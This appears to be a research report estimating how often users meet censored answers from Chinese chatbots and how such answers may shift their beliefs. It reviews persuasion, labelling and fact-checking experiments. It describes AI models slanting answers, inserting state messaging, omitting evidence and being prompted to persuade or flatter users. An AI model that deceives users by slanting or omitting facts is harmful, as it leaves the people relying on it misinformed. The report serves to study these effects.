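| Censored answers per user per year | 0.0017 | 0.17 | 3.2 |

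In the middle case, a user gets a censored answer about once every six years. In the low case this happens about once every 600 years, and in the high case three times a year. Both extremes are unlikely, since every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction.

The weakest assumption is the share of political conversations that touch on China, because nobody seems to have measured it. If that share were 10% and the other assumptions stayed at their middle values, a user would get a censored answer about every two years. The censorship rates are also uncertain, since published refusal rates range from 2% to 86%. For the share of conversations that are political, the low value is Claude's American figure and the high value is Zu's figure for sub-Saharan Africa.

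The estimate would be too low if Chinese models also slant their answers about other countries. CEIAS tested this with 5,760 questions about 37 countries and entities. About a quarter of DeepSeek's answers on politically sensitive topics contained Communist Party messaging, whichever country the question was about. If a fifth of political conversations touch on such topics, a user in the middle case would get about one slanted answer every two years.

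Individual users also differ widely from the average. A student who asks DeepSeek one question a week about modern Chinese history would get 26 censored answers a year at the middle rate. Someone who cares five times as much about politics as the average user, but has no special interest in China, would still get less than one a year.

Wary users may also take their sensitive questions to another model. A Shanghai student who did this told Melbourne Asia Review that she trusted ChatGPT more with complaints about her university. Similarly, a German who uses DeepSeek for homework and ChatGPT for politics would rarely encounter DeepSeek's political leanings.

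Censored answers are rare for any one user, but a million users in the middle case would together receive about 170,000 of them a year. Whether that matters depends on how they affect the people who read them.

### How much conversations with AI change beliefs

Several experiments measured people's beliefs before and after they used a chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue against economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, asked people to research immigration, climate change, criminal justice or COVID-19. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested how people respond when a chatbot fact-checks a headline. The table also includes two experiments discussed earlier, *Just the Facts*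 and the study by Liu and colleagues at two Norwegian universities, who told Americans that a chatbot was American or Chinese.

| Source | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 Americans | Discuss a misconception they held with ChatGPT, which argued against it | Without any warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 |
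| Liu and colleagues | 403 Americans | Debate government surveillance or social media with GPT-4o | Opinions moved 10 points out of 100 toward the model's side |
| *Just the Facts*, second study | 903 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory | Discuss the theory with GPT-5.2, which argued against it | Belief fell by 14.6 points out of 100, compared with 1.4 after a chat about something else |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 1,147 people in Britain | Research two political issues with a chatbot or a search engine | The gap between belief in true and false statements grew by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale |
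| *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* | 705 Americans | Have chatbots check headlines | People adjusted their beliefs to the chatbot's verdict, even when it was wrong or inconclusive |

Part of the change in the first two experiments may not be due to the AI. The researchers chose people with a definite opinion, or assigned the model to argue against whatever opinion they had, and people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. *Just the Facts* included a control group to measure this, and belief in that group fell by only 1.4 points, so most of the change in that experiment was due to the AI.

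The models in these persuasion experiments were told to change people's minds, whereas a chatbot answering a question about Xinjiang usually isn't. But in the first study of *Just the Facts*, with 1,290 participants, the model was just as effective when the researchers told it only to inform people. Belief fell by 11.6 points in that group and by 10.9 when the model tried to persuade. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) cites another experiment in which general-purpose models that leaned toward the Democrats shifted American voters' preferences by 3.9 points.

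Facts seem to account for most of the effect. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Neither telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds nor halving the length of its answers made a clear difference. Even a single tailored message reduced belief by 11.8 points, so a person who asks one question and leaves can still be influenced.

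People who look something up, as in the British experiment, are closer to ordinary users. Researching an issue raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones, and chatbots worked about as well as search engines. Luettgau and colleagues had planned to treat a difference of up to 0.05 points as negligible. Their estimate ranges from 0.09 points in favour of search to 0.13 in favour of chatbots, so the true difference could be somewhat larger than 0.05.

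Among a further 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter the user did not increase its effect. This seems to contradict the other experiments, possibly because the persuasive model argued for a randomly chosen side, which matched the person's own view half the time. The model may also never have discussed some of the many statements that participants rated.

The chatbots in the British study were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Mistral model. The study's good result depends on the models mostly giving accurate information, so it is no reassurance about a model that gives a false account of Xinjiang. The fact-checking experiment is more relevant, because participants followed the chatbot even when it was wrong.

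Most of these effects could be short-lived, since the researchers measured beliefs soon after the conversation. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* lists long-term effects among the questions for future research. The best evidence that an effect can last comes from the 2024 conspiracy experiment that *Just the Facts* replicates, in which the effect was still present two months later.

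### People with little trust in institutions

None of these experiments reports its effect separately for people who distrust government, courts or the media. *Just the Facts* comes closest because it tested people who believed conspiracy theories, and such belief is often used as a proxy for an anti-establishment outlook. Participants began about 80% sure of their theory, such as that the moon landing was faked or that 9/11 was an inside job. Among those who had thought their theory more likely true than false, 23% thought it more likely false after the conversation with GPT-5.2, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

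The researchers pooled their second study with the two original experiments (2,594 people in all) and found a larger effect among participants who reported more trust in AI. But even people whose trust was one standard deviation below average lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than similar people in the control groups. Conspiracy believers and non-believers trusted AI about equally, so people who suspect the government of a cover-up don't necessarily distrust AI.

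The participants had signed up for paid online studies, which the most distrustful people may never do. Those people might also respond differently to an AI that agreed with them. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research in which language models promoted conspiracy beliefs as well as reducing them.

Using a chatbot does not seem to change how much people trust institutions in the short run. Luettgau and colleagues asked about trust in institutions, experts, media and technology before and after the 18-minute research task. They found no clear change, and no clear difference between chatbots and search engines. Regularly asking DeepSeek about German politics for a year might have a different effect.

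The conspiracy experiments also suggest that a model can affect what users believe by leaving out evidence that would correct them. Suppose someone is 80% sure that Western governments invented the reports of mass detention in Xinjiang. If the effect were as large as in the second study, an uncensored model such as ChatGPT might reduce this to 67% by presenting the evidence. A Chinese model that omitted the evidence would not persuade them of anything new, but it would leave them at 80%, more mistaken than if they had asked ChatGPT.

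### Telling people where a model comes from

If people discounted claims from a Chinese model, labelling its origin would limit its influence. The Norwegian experiment tested this by presenting GPT-4o under two identities. Participants read about either DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, or ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one, and then debated with it for three rounds. All 403 people in the analysis remembered the name and country afterwards.

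Labeling the model as Chinese lowered people's trust in its intentions and integrity before the conversation, but had no detectable effect on how far they changed their minds. They also did not argue back more or find the model less objective. *Just the Facts* mentions a similar result from the conspiracy experiments, which worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

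The experiment could have missed a moderate difference, because it had only enough participants to rule out a difference of about five points, half the average change. The statistical evidence for no difference was also weaker for surveillance, the political topic, than for the two topics combined. Neither topic concerned China, and an American might accept ZhengheAI's arguments about social media but resist its arguments about Taiwan.

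A warning about bias had a clearer effect. Before some of the conversations about economics, DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. This version reduced persuasion by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). People who saw it wrote more and argued back more, and 22% of them completely reversed their view, compared with 34% of people who saw no warning.

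The two results are compatible. A 28% reduction would have been about three points in the Norwegian experiment, too small to detect reliably. The messages also differed. The "Chinese" label identified the model's origin, while the warning described the model as biased against the participants' side. Most of the persuasive effect remained in both experiments. A "made in China" label alone would therefore probably reduce persuasion only a little, and a warning that names the bias might reduce it somewhat more.

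Labels also can't help people who use a Chinese model without knowing it, which *Guided Intelligence* considers possible under current European rules.

### Whether people notice what is missing

Soft censorship is harder to notice than a refusal, as *Analysis of LLM Bias* also argues, so readers are less likely to discount it. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), shows the difference in a test of three Chinese chatbots. DeepSeek refused most often, but did so clearly. Alibaba's Qwen gave longer answers, and in one of them dismissed reports of "concentration camps" for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation".

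Few people check a chatbot's sources. For *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025), Xue, Oh and colleagues had 937 Americans use ChatGPT to look up information on subjects such as vaccines, immigration and road building. In the 747 conversations they could analyse, only 7.2% of users asked for references. Some may have checked the answers in another window, and people in a paid study have less reason to care whether an answer is right. But even when users ask for references, these are of limited use if the model cites only sources that leave out the same facts as its answer.

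The counterargument is that distrustful people are hard to fool, because they expect bias and the warning experiment shows that suspicion makes people argue back. However, suspicion works better against claims than against omissions. A sceptical user can dispute Qwen's statement about the camps, but has nothing to dispute when an answer only leaves facts out.

Whom the user distrusts also matters. ChatGPT was less persuasive to the participants who had just heard that it was biased against them. A German who left ChatGPT because he thinks it shares the establishment's views may be wary of ChatGPT but not of DeepSeek. Distrust of institutions at home could then make a foreign model more persuasive. No experiment has tested this, and the general distrust found among some Chinese users would reduce any such effect.

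A stronger reason to expect a small overall effect is that most people rarely ask about China. Even an unnoticed omission can change a person's belief only if they ask the question. Omissions therefore probably have the largest effect on people who ask about China often but know little about it, such as school pupils and new importers.

No published experiment seems to have given people censored or state-aligned chatbot answers and measured what they believed afterwards. Researchers could adapt the design of *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), in which people were randomly assigned to watch TikTok videos from Chinese state media, from pro-China influencers or on unrelated subjects. Participants then gave their views of China, its economy and its political system, and were invited to sign a petition commemorating the Tiananmen protests.

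An experiment with chatbots could have one group ask Qwen about cotton from Xinjiang, a second ask an uncensored derivative of the same model the same question, and a third ask about something else. Researchers would measure trust in institutions beforehand, and beliefs immediately afterwards and two months later. About 400 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. It would take about four times as many to detect an equally large difference in the effect between people with low and high institutional trust.
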